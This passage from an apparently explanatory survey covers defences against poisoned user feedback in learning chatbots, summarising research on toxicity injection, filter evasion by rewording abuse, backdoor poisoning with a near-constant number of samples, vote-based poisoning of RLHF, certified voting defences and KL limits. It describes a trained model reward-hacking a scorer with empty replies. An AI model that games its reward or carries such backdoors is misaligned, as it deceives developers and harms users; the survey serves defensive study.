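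This does not explain every result. Discarding whole users removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing else, yet it gave the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. The filter may also have damaged the small validation set, 24 texts that the researchers used for decisions such as when to stop training.

A filter that learns what is normal from its users can't correct a mistake that most of the relevant examples share. To catch it, the developer needs an independent source of judgement, such as trusted examples of subtle abuse or a classifier that never learned from these users.

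### What filtering costs honest users

Against label-flipping trolls, the combined method removed 83% of the bad examples (its recall), but nearly half of the examples it removed were good (its precision was 54%).

In a set of 200 texts, the trolls submit about 100 and mislabel 80. If the figures refer to mislabelled texts, the filter removes about 123 texts, of which about 66 are mislabelled and 57 are correctly labelled. The trolls supplied only 20 correct labels, so at least 37 of the 57 came from helpers, who lose more than a third of their contributions. If the figures instead count everything a troll submits as bad, the helpers lose about 71 of their 100 texts.

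This can still be worthwhile for the developer. Under the first reading, 77 texts remain, and about 14 of them have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 18%, and the classifier improves even though it has lost most of its data.

The filter probably affects some users more than others. It removes labels that differ from the model's predictions, so people who agree with the majority lose little. But someone who recognises an insult that most people miss may look exactly like a troll who labels harmless text unsafe. If the system also gives less weight to everything such people submit, it loses the most useful feedback on that kind of insult, and they may never learn that their labels were ignored.

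### Real conversations with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried filtering real conversations between BlenderBot 3 and the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those (13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. The test used 527 messages from 81 conversations. A majority vote of three crowdworkers decided whether each message was a good response.

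The users had not labelled their messages, so there were no false labels to look for. The researchers instead used the score of an existing safety classifier as *f* and averaged its scores for the same user's other messages to get *g*. Over a range of settings, Soft PURR identified the poor messages more accurately than a filter that evaluated each message alone.

This supports the idea that troublemakers misbehave repeatedly, and the evidence comes from real chatbot users. But the crowdworkers also marked messages as poor for being nonsensical or off topic, which a safety classifier isn't designed to detect. More importantly, Ju and colleagues measured how well the filter finds poor messages but did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, so they did not test whether filtering makes the chatbot better or safer. They also left open whether the remaining errors would build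 up over repeated updates.

A filter that relies on a person's record needs enough material from each person, and an attacker can keep each record short by using many accounts. *WAPP* (2026) gives an example with a firewall that learns from live traffic which web requests to allow. The test data contained 1,080 clean records and 116 poisoned ones, with the poisoned records spread over 60 internet addresses, about two per address. Capping how much each address could contribute made no difference. The full set of checks reduced the share of contaminated rules from 73% to 11%, even though 40 poisoned records still passed the filter, partly because later steps restricted what the firewall could learn from the records that remained.

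### Asking users to check one another

A developer can also ask users to review what other users have taught the system. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) describes Safebot, a chatbot whose users teach it replies in plain language. Safebot stores each reply with the sentence that should prompt it, without changing its weights.

If Safebot says something offensive, a user can object with a remark such as "Watch your language!" Safebot then asks the user whether the reply was offensive or merely unrelated. It deletes an unrelated reply and moves an offensive one to a list of malicious replies. When someone later tries to teach it a new reply, Safebot compares the reply's meaning with both the accepted and the malicious ones, and refuses to learn it if the closest match is malicious. Safebot also deletes everything taught by users who repeatedly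 teach it offensive replies.

Trolls can abuse this process by complaining about good replies. Safebot therefore counts how often it has used each reply without criticism, subtracts 10 for every complaint, and investigates only when the count falls to zero or below. It investigates a new reply after one complaint, but a reply used 25 times without criticism only after three. Only the first reply that each user reports as offensive goes onto the malicious list, which limits how far one person can corrupt the filter.

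*Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) reports a four-person pilot in which one participant taught Safebot dozens of mostly offensive replies and another objected to some of them. When the last participant tried to teach Safebot two offensive replies, it refused one. In a later experiment with 192 participants, the first 93 taught 564 replies to a version without the complaint process. Of the others, 52 then talked to Safebot and 47 to the version that could not investigate complaints. Both started with the same replies.

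Participants found Safebot significantly more interesting and enjoyable than the unprotected version, but not less offensive. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more offensive language, Safebot scored 2.11 and the unprotected version 1.74, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that people spent more time discussing offensive replies with Safebot. They also report that Safebot became less offensive over time, while the unprotected version became more offensive.

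Users correctly reported nine offensive replies and five unrelated ones, so people will report bad replies when asked. But the experiment can't show whether their reports would keep up with hundreds of determined trolls, because only 16 of the 192 participants were nasty, even though the instructions invited them to be. One participant refused to teach a computer offensive speech because it would learn that easily enough from the internet.

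Safebot acts on individual complaints. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) instead has several users label the same text and uses the pattern of their labels to work out whom to believe. If two users agree about nearly every text and a third nearly always gives the opposite answer, the third user's labels are just as informative as the others' once the developer reverses them.

Ilagan does this with latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes the texts fall into two hidden groups. It estimates how likely each user is to call a text safe in each group, then assigns every text to the group that best fits all the labels it received. It does not read the texts. Because consistent liars give the opposite labels from honest users, the labels alone are not enough to identify the safe group. Ilagan therefore assumes that most texts are safe, which should be true of any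 decent chatbot's output.

He tested the method on 200 texts with 50 simulated users. Five users labelled each text, and the honest ones made mistakes 5% of the time. When 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the same number of trolls labelled mostly at random, its accuracy was poor, sometimes below that of the majority vote, because random labels, unlike consistently flipped ones, give no information about the correct labels.

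Ilagan argues that a consistent majority of trolls would overwhelm the method of Ju and colleagues. This is plausible, but he did not compare their method directly with his own. His method requires more work from users, who would each have to label 20 texts on average, possibly including extracts from other people's private conversations. It can't use labels from anyone who gives every text the same label. It also relies on most texts being safe, which may not hold in a small batch. If trolls flooded one batch with abuse, the method might mistake the unsafe group for the safe one and reverse most of the labels.

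### Chatbots retrained on abusive conversations

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues tested a fuller version of the learning loop in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023). They had chatbots talk to users, retrained the chatbots on what the users had written, and measured how often the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies. One chatbot was built on BART, a language model with 140 million weights, and the other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million. For ethical and practical reasons, other chatbots played both the ordinary users and the attackers. The attackers could talk to the chatbot but had no access to its training.

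After retraining on clean conversations, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 0.6% of toxic messages. This rose to as much as 13.8% when 1% of the conversations contained abuse, and 60.5% when 30% did. Replies to ordinary messages were harder to corrupt, with at most 0.1% toxic when 1% of conversations contained abuse, and 22.0% when 30% did. BlenderBot was more resistant, giving toxic replies to at most 7.6% of ordinary messages. Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because its earlier training data emphasised empathy and other good conversational habits.

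They then added a training filter and repeated the strongest attack on the BART chatbot, in which 30% of conversations contained abuse. The table shows how many replies were toxic when the attackers ignored the filter and when they reworded their abuse to evade such filters. The combined defence checks both the training data and the chatbot's replies.

| Defence | Toxic messages, plain abuse | Toxic messages, reworded abuse | Ordinary messages, plain abuse | Ordinary messages, reworded abuse |
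|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| Training filter | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Training and output filters | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The training filter was very effective against plain abuse, but the conditions favoured it. It had been trained on toxic language similar to the attackers'. The researchers also used the same classifier to filter the data and to count the toxic replies, so any plain abuse it missed would have escaped both the filter and the count. When they used a filter trained only on insults, recall on the BART chatbot's conversations fell from 97% to 70%.

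Attackers removed much of the filter's protection by rewording their messages. They did not need access to the developer's filter, because they could practise on a different, publicly available classifier. Adding an output filter halved the toxic replies to toxic messages.

The training filter did better against attackers who tried to make the chatbot respond abusively only to messages containing a particular word. It reduced their success on the BART chatbot from 89.6% to 0.02%, because removing most of the poisoned examples was enough to break the association between the word and the abuse. When the attackers reworded the abuse, they still succeeded 46.6% of the time.

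Weeks and colleagues did not simulate user accounts, so their experiments can't show whether removing repeat offenders would have stopped these attacks. SafetyMix does track users, but it does not retrain a chatbot.

### Filters built on language models

A filter trained on one collection of abuse may miss other kinds. Large language models contain information about many more kinds, and developers have already trained many of these models to refuse harmful requests. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this refusal behaviour to filter training conversations without needing labelled examples. It gives Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat a conversation, asks whether it is safe to write the next message, and marks the conversation as toxic if the model assigns "no" at least as high a probability as "yes".

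The filter's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.3%. On the same material, OpenAI's moderation service scored 74.5% and Google's Perspective service scored 70%. These scores are for the versions available at the time, so they can't be used to judge the companies' current filters.

Cheruvu and colleagues found that a good score did not result in a safe chatbot. They trained a LLaMA-2 chatbot on data that was either 30% openly offensive or 10% toxic in ways that depend on context, such as agreeing with abuse or ignoring signs that a user may harm themselves. They then counted its toxic replies to toxic messages.

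| Training | Offensive | Toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic data added | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Language-model filter removes toxic examples | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Filter replaces toxic replies with a stock reply | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Replacement plus preference training | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Removal achieved so little partly because a filter that misses a small share of toxic examples can still leave enough to change a chatbot. The offensive set contained 12,000 toxic examples among 40,000. If a filter catches nine in ten of them and removes nothing else, 1,200 toxic examples remain among 29,200, or about 4%. Weeks and colleagues had already found that abuse in 1% of conversations could noticeably change a chatbot.

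Replacing the toxic replies that the filter caught worked better than deleting the exchanges, because it gave the chatbot examples of how to answer such messages harmlessly. Preference training goes further by showing the chatbot both the toxic and the harmless reply to the same message and making the harmless one more likely. Cheruvu and colleagues argue that this teaches the chatbot a general preference that also covers toxic examples the filter missed.

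The method's results still depend on the filter. With OpenAI's moderation service as the filter and replies tailored to each conversation, the full method left 15.4% of replies to offensive messages toxic, compared with 8.8% for a chatbot trained on clean data. Cheruvu and colleagues report that their method can tolerate a filter that catches only 15% of one type of toxicity. This was roughly true for biased opinions and for ignoring risks to the user, but for agreement with abuse, the most common type, 46% of replies were still toxic.

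They also repeated the attack of Weeks and colleagues on a retrained BART chatbot, including the rewording. With no defence, 54.8% of replies to toxic messages were toxic. The older combination of training and output filters reduced this to 18.1%, and the new method reduced it to 0.6%. The attackers had designed their rewording to evade older classifiers, so this was an easier test for the new one. In a separate experiment, attackers with full access to the language-model filter lowered its recall by 52 percentage points, but the LLaMA-2 chatbot still gave toxic replies to only 7.9% of toxic messages. This is good evidence for replacement combined with preference training, but the models are small and several generations old, and the research group overlaps with the one that devised the attack.

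All these filters look for material that a careful reader would recognise as toxic, but harmless material can also weaken a model's safety training. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests of a filter on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The filter scored each example by how much it was likely to reduce safety and removed the riskiest 20%. Training on the remaining data did less damage than training on the full collections, but some models still ended up much less safe than before. Training on all of Alpaca, one of the collections, hardly affected Llama 3's safety but severely weakened Qwen2.5's. A developer who has found a safe share of data to remove for one model therefore can't assume that the same share will work for another.

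Checking for quality does not solve this problem either. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the best examples removes some openly harmful ones, but the remaining examples can still weaken safety. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language-model judge and three detectors of unusual text mostly failed to find any of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary contributions. The best configuration reached an F1 score of only 0.378.

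## Limiting the effect of bad data that filters miss

Some bad data will get past any filter. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attackers could defeat common data-cleaning defences by tailoring poisoned data to them. Developers can respond by building a better filter or by limiting how much harm the missed examples can do.

A filter can catch most bad examples and still leave enough to change a system, as the experiments with retrained chatbots showed. A separate safeguard is to limit the effect of the data, so that a given number of examples can't change the system by more than a stated amount, whatever they contain. The developer doesn't have to work out which examples are bad, but the limit restrains honest users as much as dishonest ones.

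### Caps on each account

The simplest limit is to cap how much one account can contribute to an update. In the earlier example, one person supplies 500 of the 1,000 ratings on a rare topic. If the developer accepts at most 20 ratings per account in each batch, and nobody else exceeds the cap, that person supplies 20 of the remaining 520, or just under 4%. The developer could instead keep all the ratings and give every account the same total weight.

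Both versions waste good feedback. A programmer who uses a coding assistant all day probably notices more of its mistakes than someone who tries it once, but equal weights give both users the same influence.

Both also depend on how hard it is to open accounts. With 25 accounts, the same person is back to 500 ratings. The cap per internet address in the *WAPP* firewall test failed for this reason. Fees, phone verification or a waiting period before a new account's ratings count would make it harder to use many accounts, but not impossible.

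### Counting bad examples instead of measuring their share

A cap set as a percentage may become too loose as the dataset grows, because adding honest data does not always dilute the effect of the bad. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

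The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. This is closer to how chatbots learn from users. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies had not varied the mixture this way and often reported only the percentage of poisoned data.

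Capping each account at a percentage of the training data is risky because the cap allows more examples as the service grows, while the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may stay about the same. A cap of 0.1% allows one account 100 examples in a batch of 100,000, but 1,000 in a batch of a million.

The result may not apply to every kind of harm. The earlier example of drift assumed that the share of bad examples determines where the chatbot ends up, which is reasonable when good and bad examples give different answers to the same messages. A backdoor's trigger appears in no clean example, so little in the clean data contradicts the behavior it sets off. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Their attacker could write the poisoned documents freely, whereas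 people who rate a chatbot's replies do not write those replies.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested an attacker in this weaker position, who could only send prompts and vote on the replies. In the standard experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest represented ordinary feedback. The researchers then measured how often the retrained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

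| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 5% before; 51% to 65% after | No effect at moderate doses |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | No effect at moderate doses |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

The study also has higher figures, 97% for choosing between two answers and 93% for answering freely, but in those tests the attacker had direct access to the training data. Free answers are the more realistic test for ordinary users, who rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. Invented facts and false news hardly spread to free answers. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of free answers were poisoned. Insecure code did spread to free answers, perhaps because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more likely.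 Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. A hundred of them measurably affected the model's choice between true and false news, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the attack because it is mostly about other subjects.

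With a cap of 20 ratings per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 200 examples, which is only an inconvenience. The study did not test caps or any other defence. It used two open models with about 7 billion weights each and simulated the feedback logs, so its success rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO. With DPO, another common method, the figures for invented facts were only 11% for choosing and 5% for answering freely, although the paper describes the effects as comparable.

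### Testing what data does before accepting it

A developer can measure the effect of new data before accepting it, instead of limiting its amount. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) with SpamBayes, a program that learns from labelled email. Their attacker sent spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on it, SpamBayes treated those words as signs of spam and started blocking legitimate email. The attacker needed to control only 1% of the training messages to make the program useless. The messages were correctly labelled as spam, so a check for false labels would have missed them.

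A defence called "reject on negative impact" trains the spam filter once on 20 sample messages and once on the same 20 plus the message under test, and compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes. In a small trial, every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between these values separated the two groups perfectly.

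The defence failed against attacks on a single future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. None of the 50 test messages resembled the bid, so the test did not reveal the damage. A backdoor in a chatbot would also go undetected unless the test happened to include the trigger.

Nelson and colleagues tested one message at a time against a training set of 20, where a single message can have a large effect. One message among millions would have too small an effect to measure, and retraining a language model for each one would take far too much compute. A chatbot developer would instead have to test a batch of messages by training a copy of the current checkpoint on it and comparing the copy with the original on trusted questions. This could reveal examples that do harm only in combination, but it would also let a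 few attackers block everybody's feedback by making the batch fail. Testing the batch in smaller groups of accounts would reduce that loss but require more training runs.

### Robust averaging

A developer can also change how the system combines contributions, so that a few extreme ones have little effect. Suppose 100 accounts each propose a change to one of a model's weights. Ninety-nine propose +1 and an attacker proposes −1,000. The average is about −9, so one account has reversed the direction of learning. The median, or middle value, is still +1. The developer could also discard the five highest and five lowest proposals before averaging, which again gives +1, or limit every proposal to between −2 and +2, which gives an average of 0.97.

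This method is called robust averaging, and it works best when attackers are few and their proposals are extreme. Attackers who stay within the normal range can still shift the average, and the median fails once attackers make up more than half of the contributors, which may take very few accounts on a rare topic. Like a filter, robust averaging can discard honest minority feedback, such as the only three reports of a dangerous answer.

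Some robust training methods come with proofs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, mention a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues that provably keeps a poisoned model close to the one that clean data would have produced. The proof makes assumptions about the distribution of the clean data that would be hard to justify for a public chatbot, because honest users talk about everything from tax returns to poetry and their interests change from week to week.

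### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi developed a defence that does not require such assumptions. It divides the training data into shares, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a share based only on its content, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different share.

Suppose 101 models vote on whether a message is abusive, and the result is 80 to 21. Adding or removing one training example changes only one share, so it affects at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from the majority to the minority. After 29 changes, the result is 51 to 50 and the majority still wins. A 30th could make it 50 to 51. In general, the number of changes that the result can withstand is

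⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2⌋

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here, this gives 29 in either case.

The guarantee covers 29 altered examples only if each stays in its original share, as it does when an attacker can change only labels and the assignment rule ignores labels. If the attacker can rewrite the whole example, it may move to a different share. It then counts as one removal and one addition and can change two votes, so the guarantee covers only 14 altered examples.

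A developer could assign whole accounts to shares instead of single examples. By the same reasoning, 29 accounts could not overturn a result of 80 to 21, no matter how many ratings each submitted. This is an inference from the theorem, which Levine and Feizi did not test on accounts. One person with 30 accounts could overturn the result if each account landed in a different share whose model had voted with the majority and changed that model's vote. With random assignment, an attacker would need about 47 accounts on average to reach 30 such shares.

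Voting can reduce accuracy because each model learns from so little data. On a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 models together classified 95.85% of test images correctly. For at least half of the test images, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change if up to 448 training images were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, 50 models reached only 70.16% accuracy, and the guarantee held for up to 9 added or removed images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the guarantee to 5 images, because each model had only about 200 images to learn from.

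The defense reduced accuracy much less when the attacker could change only labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and the guarantee covered 392 changed labels. This is encouraging for systems that learn from ratings, but only if the developer can trust the material that people rate, which is harder with chatbots because users also write the prompts.

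Later work extended the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting among models that learn well from little data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if an unproven conjecture is true. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors whose triggers work only if the attacker poisons some training data.

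Deployed chatbots are still far from having such a guarantee. The theorem covers models that choose one answer from a fixed list, but 101 chatbots would rarely write the same paragraph. A vote among *k* models can also withstand at most *k*/2 changes, so a guarantee against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. The models could start from a shared checkpoint only if the attacker's data had never influenced it.

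Voting might be more practical for a smaller classifier within the learning loop, such as the training filter. But the guarantee would cover only the classifier's decisions, not the behaviour of the chatbot that learns from the data the classifier accepts. Like a filter that learns from its users, voting can't correct a mistake that most users share.

### Poisoning across a series of updates

The voting guarantee applies to one training set, but a system that keeps learning gives attackers another opportunity with every update. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine whether such a system can still approach the best possible model. They treat learning as a series of tasks, each with its own data. After each task, the system chooses new weights that fit the new data while staying close to the old weights, by minimising

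average error on the new data + ½ × (weighted distance from the old weights)²

The defender chooses the weighting, which determines how strongly the system resists change in each direction, while the attacker adds errors to the data. Learning converges if the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible model shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if that number stays fixed however long learning continues. It is bounded if the allowed size of each attack grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast. It is shifted if the errors push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

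| Frequency | Size | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a weighting designed for the attack |

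The two negative results show that in some cases no choice of weighting can ensure convergence, but not that every defence fails in practice. When shifted attacks are frequent, the defender can't distinguish the poison from a real change in the world. The honest objections in the earlier coding assistant example would resemble these attacks, because they continue through every update and always push the same way.

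Task-to-task verification deals with infrequent attacks. An unusually large change in the weights may mean that the latest data is poisoned, or that clean data is correcting damage from earlier poison. Hu and Duan therefore calculate a score from the last two changes together, in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, at least one of the last two tasks was probably poisoned. The score doesn't show which, so the system restores the weights it had before both updates.

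The proof uses a calculated threshold instead of the recent average. It also assumes that the model is a linear regression, that the attacker changes only labels, and that the tasks together provide enough information to learn from. Ignoring constants, poisoning then adds at most *K*²/*T* to the error, where *K* is the number of poisoned tasks and *T* is the total number of tasks. If the number of poisoned tasks stays at 10, *K*²/*T* falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.1 after 1,000. If the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten, it rises from 1 to 10 over the same period, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

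In experiments on image collections divided into 100 tasks, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 randomly chosen tasks. The method detected every attack, including those on a nonlinear network that the proof does not cover. On one collection, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. But the guarantee depends on whether an attacker stops after 10 poisoned tasks or continues at the same rate, and an experiment with 100 tasks can't show which will happen.

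Applying the method to a chatbot would also require approximations, because the full version stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* weights, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation that reduces this to a multiple of *p*. More importantly, their theory concerns attacks that make a model worse overall. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged could do serious harm without noticeably increasing the average error.

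Dividing learning into tasks also weakens the many defences that assume only a small fraction of the training data is bad, which is plausible for one large collection but not for every small update. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the data for one task and has no access to the model or to any other task.

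In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object into five tasks of two. In the third task, the attacker corrupted all the training images of one kind, for example by blurring them, but left the labels correct. When the model learned all ten kinds together, the corruption hardly affected its accuracy on the other tasks. When it learned the tasks in sequence, its final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. A second learning method, which performed poorly even on clean data, lost much less accuracy.

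A simple accuracy check would probably miss the attack. If the developer tests the model on images set aside from the new task, those images have the same corruption, and the model does reasonably well on them. Here too, the developer needs test data from an independent source.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task, examining how the model's internal responses change during training, and returning to the checkpoint if the change looks suspicious. Their detector caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every kind of object in a task and 60% of those that corrupted half. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first test and 86.2% in the second, but 92% of the tasks were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 92%. These figures imply that about half of the tasks it flagged in the first test were clean, and more than two thirds in the second, so a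 developer who used it would discard a lot of good data.

This attacker had to corrupt most of the chosen images to do much damage, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents among billions of words to plant a backdoor. A backdoor can take less bad data because it can exist alongside what the model learns from the clean data in an update, which broad damage has to outweigh. A developer therefore has reason to limit both the share of untrusted data in each update and the number of examples from any one source.

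Mixing trusted older examples into every update reduces the share of bad data. Pawlak and colleagues found that this weakens their attack, though they consider it unrealistic to assume that all stored examples are clean. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that stored old examples withstood occasional attacks better than a standard method that only limited changes to the weights, but did significantly worse when poisoning was frequent. Adding old examples does not change the number of poisoned ones, so it may offer little protection against a backdoor.

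## Constraining what the system is rewarded for and how far it can move

Limits on bad data do little when the data comes from honest users but the reward signal is flawed. Training on thumbs-up ratings favours any response that earns them, whether it is useful, flattering or false. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in a way the developer did not intend.

Constrained learning increases a system's reward while limiting how its behaviour may change. One method is a penalty that reduces the reward as the system moves away from a reference model, usually a checkpoint that the developer trusts. A hard limit rules out any update that moves the system further than a set distance, no matter how much reward it would bring. Shielding applies fixed rules to the system's choices and replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Hard limits and shields are interlocks,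 but a penalty is not, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### What a penalty for distance does

Developers usually measure the distance between two language models by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(new, reference) = sum over all answers of p(new) × ln[p(new) / p(reference)]

Here *p* is the probability that a model gives a certain answer. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. Training with a penalty then maximises

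expected reward − b × KL(new, reference)

where *b* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/b), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why, call this solution the target and the sum before rescaling *Z*. The objective is then equal to b × ln Z − b × KL(new, target). Only the second part depends on the new model, and it costs nothing exactly when the new model matches the target.

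Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some question with probability 0.001, and users' ratings give that answer a reward 1 higher than any other. At *b* = 0.5, training multiplies the answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 0.7%. At *b* = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 96%. A reward advantage of 5 at *b* = 0.5 would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the advantage to *b* matters. A value of *b* that a developer chose by trial and error may therefore be too low once the system finds an answer that users like much more.

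The penalty depends on how far the new model moves from the reference model, not on whether the change is harmful. If the new model always gives the same answer, its divergence from the reference is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the reference probability of that answer. The divergence is 2.3 nats for an answer the reference gives one time in ten and 6.9 nats for one it gives one time in a thousand, whether the answer is an insult or a much better explanation. The penalty therefore discourages harmful behaviour only if the reference model rarely shows it. If the reference already tends to agree with users, training the new model to agree more adds little to the penalty.

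In a learning loop, the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of *b*. If each update uses the latest release as its reference, the same factor applies each time. At *b* = 0.5, the probability of the harmful answer in the example rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5.2%, 29%, 75% and 96% over five updates, even though the penalty applies throughout. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the probability stays at 0.7% however often they repeat the same training. But a fixed reference also limits improvements.

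### Hard limits on distance

A hard limit holds whatever the size of the reward. In the same example, a limit of 1 nat keeps the harmful answer at or below about 22%. A penalty with b = 0.177 gives the same result when the reward advantage is 1. This illustrates why a penalised problem can often be rewritten as a constrained one, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) does for several kinds of learning. But if the advantage doubles, the penalty lets the harmful answer rise to 99%, while the limit still holds it at 22%.

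The limit has to apply to the right quantity, because a limit on average change still allows large changes in rare situations. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), each update must keep the average divergence from the previous version below a set value. A limit of 0.01 nats averaged over 1,000 equally common questions would permit a change of 10 nats on one of them if the answers to the others stayed the same.

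Even a limit on total divergence can leave room for bad behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation. Another copy of Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the reward depended on how positive those replies sounded to an automatic scorer. A fixed penalty on divergence did not work, because the reward outweighed it once the model found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all. The researchers therefore capped the model's total divergence over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

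With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, and the scorer gave each one a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Short turns also left room for more replies, and so more reward. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in about 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

The model used most of its allowed divergence from the reference model at the start of the conversation. After a few empty turns, the reference model also predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. Ten nats is enough to make a model always do something that the reference model would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Even 20 nats looks strict when averaged over the 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in a conversation, because it comes to less than 0.08 per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise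 developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation. A model that learns by imitating trusted people cannot predict with certainty what they would do in a situation absent from its training data, so it gives some probability to simple behaviours that they would never choose. Training for reward can then make those behaviours common with little penalty. Adding examples of trusted behaviour reduces this problem extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealised learner that nobody can build, and by the paper's own account, the experiment supports only parts of the argument.

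They propose a more cautious reference model, which would consider every plausible account of how the trusted people behave and give each action the lowest probability that any of these accounts assigns to it. Where the accounts disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder would be the probability that the system asks a person for help. Any finite KL limit would then rule out actions the trusted people would never take, provided the true account of their behavior is among those considered. When they published the idea, there was no practical way to build such a reference for a large language model.

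### Fixed rules that override a learned choice

A shield restricts what a model does without trying to control what it learns. If an assistant books flights with a software tool, a shield could stop it from telling a user that a booking succeeded unless the tool has returned a confirmation. The shield would replace the unconfirmed claim with a notice that the booking failed. A shield can also act earlier, by removing forbidden actions from the model's options before it chooses.

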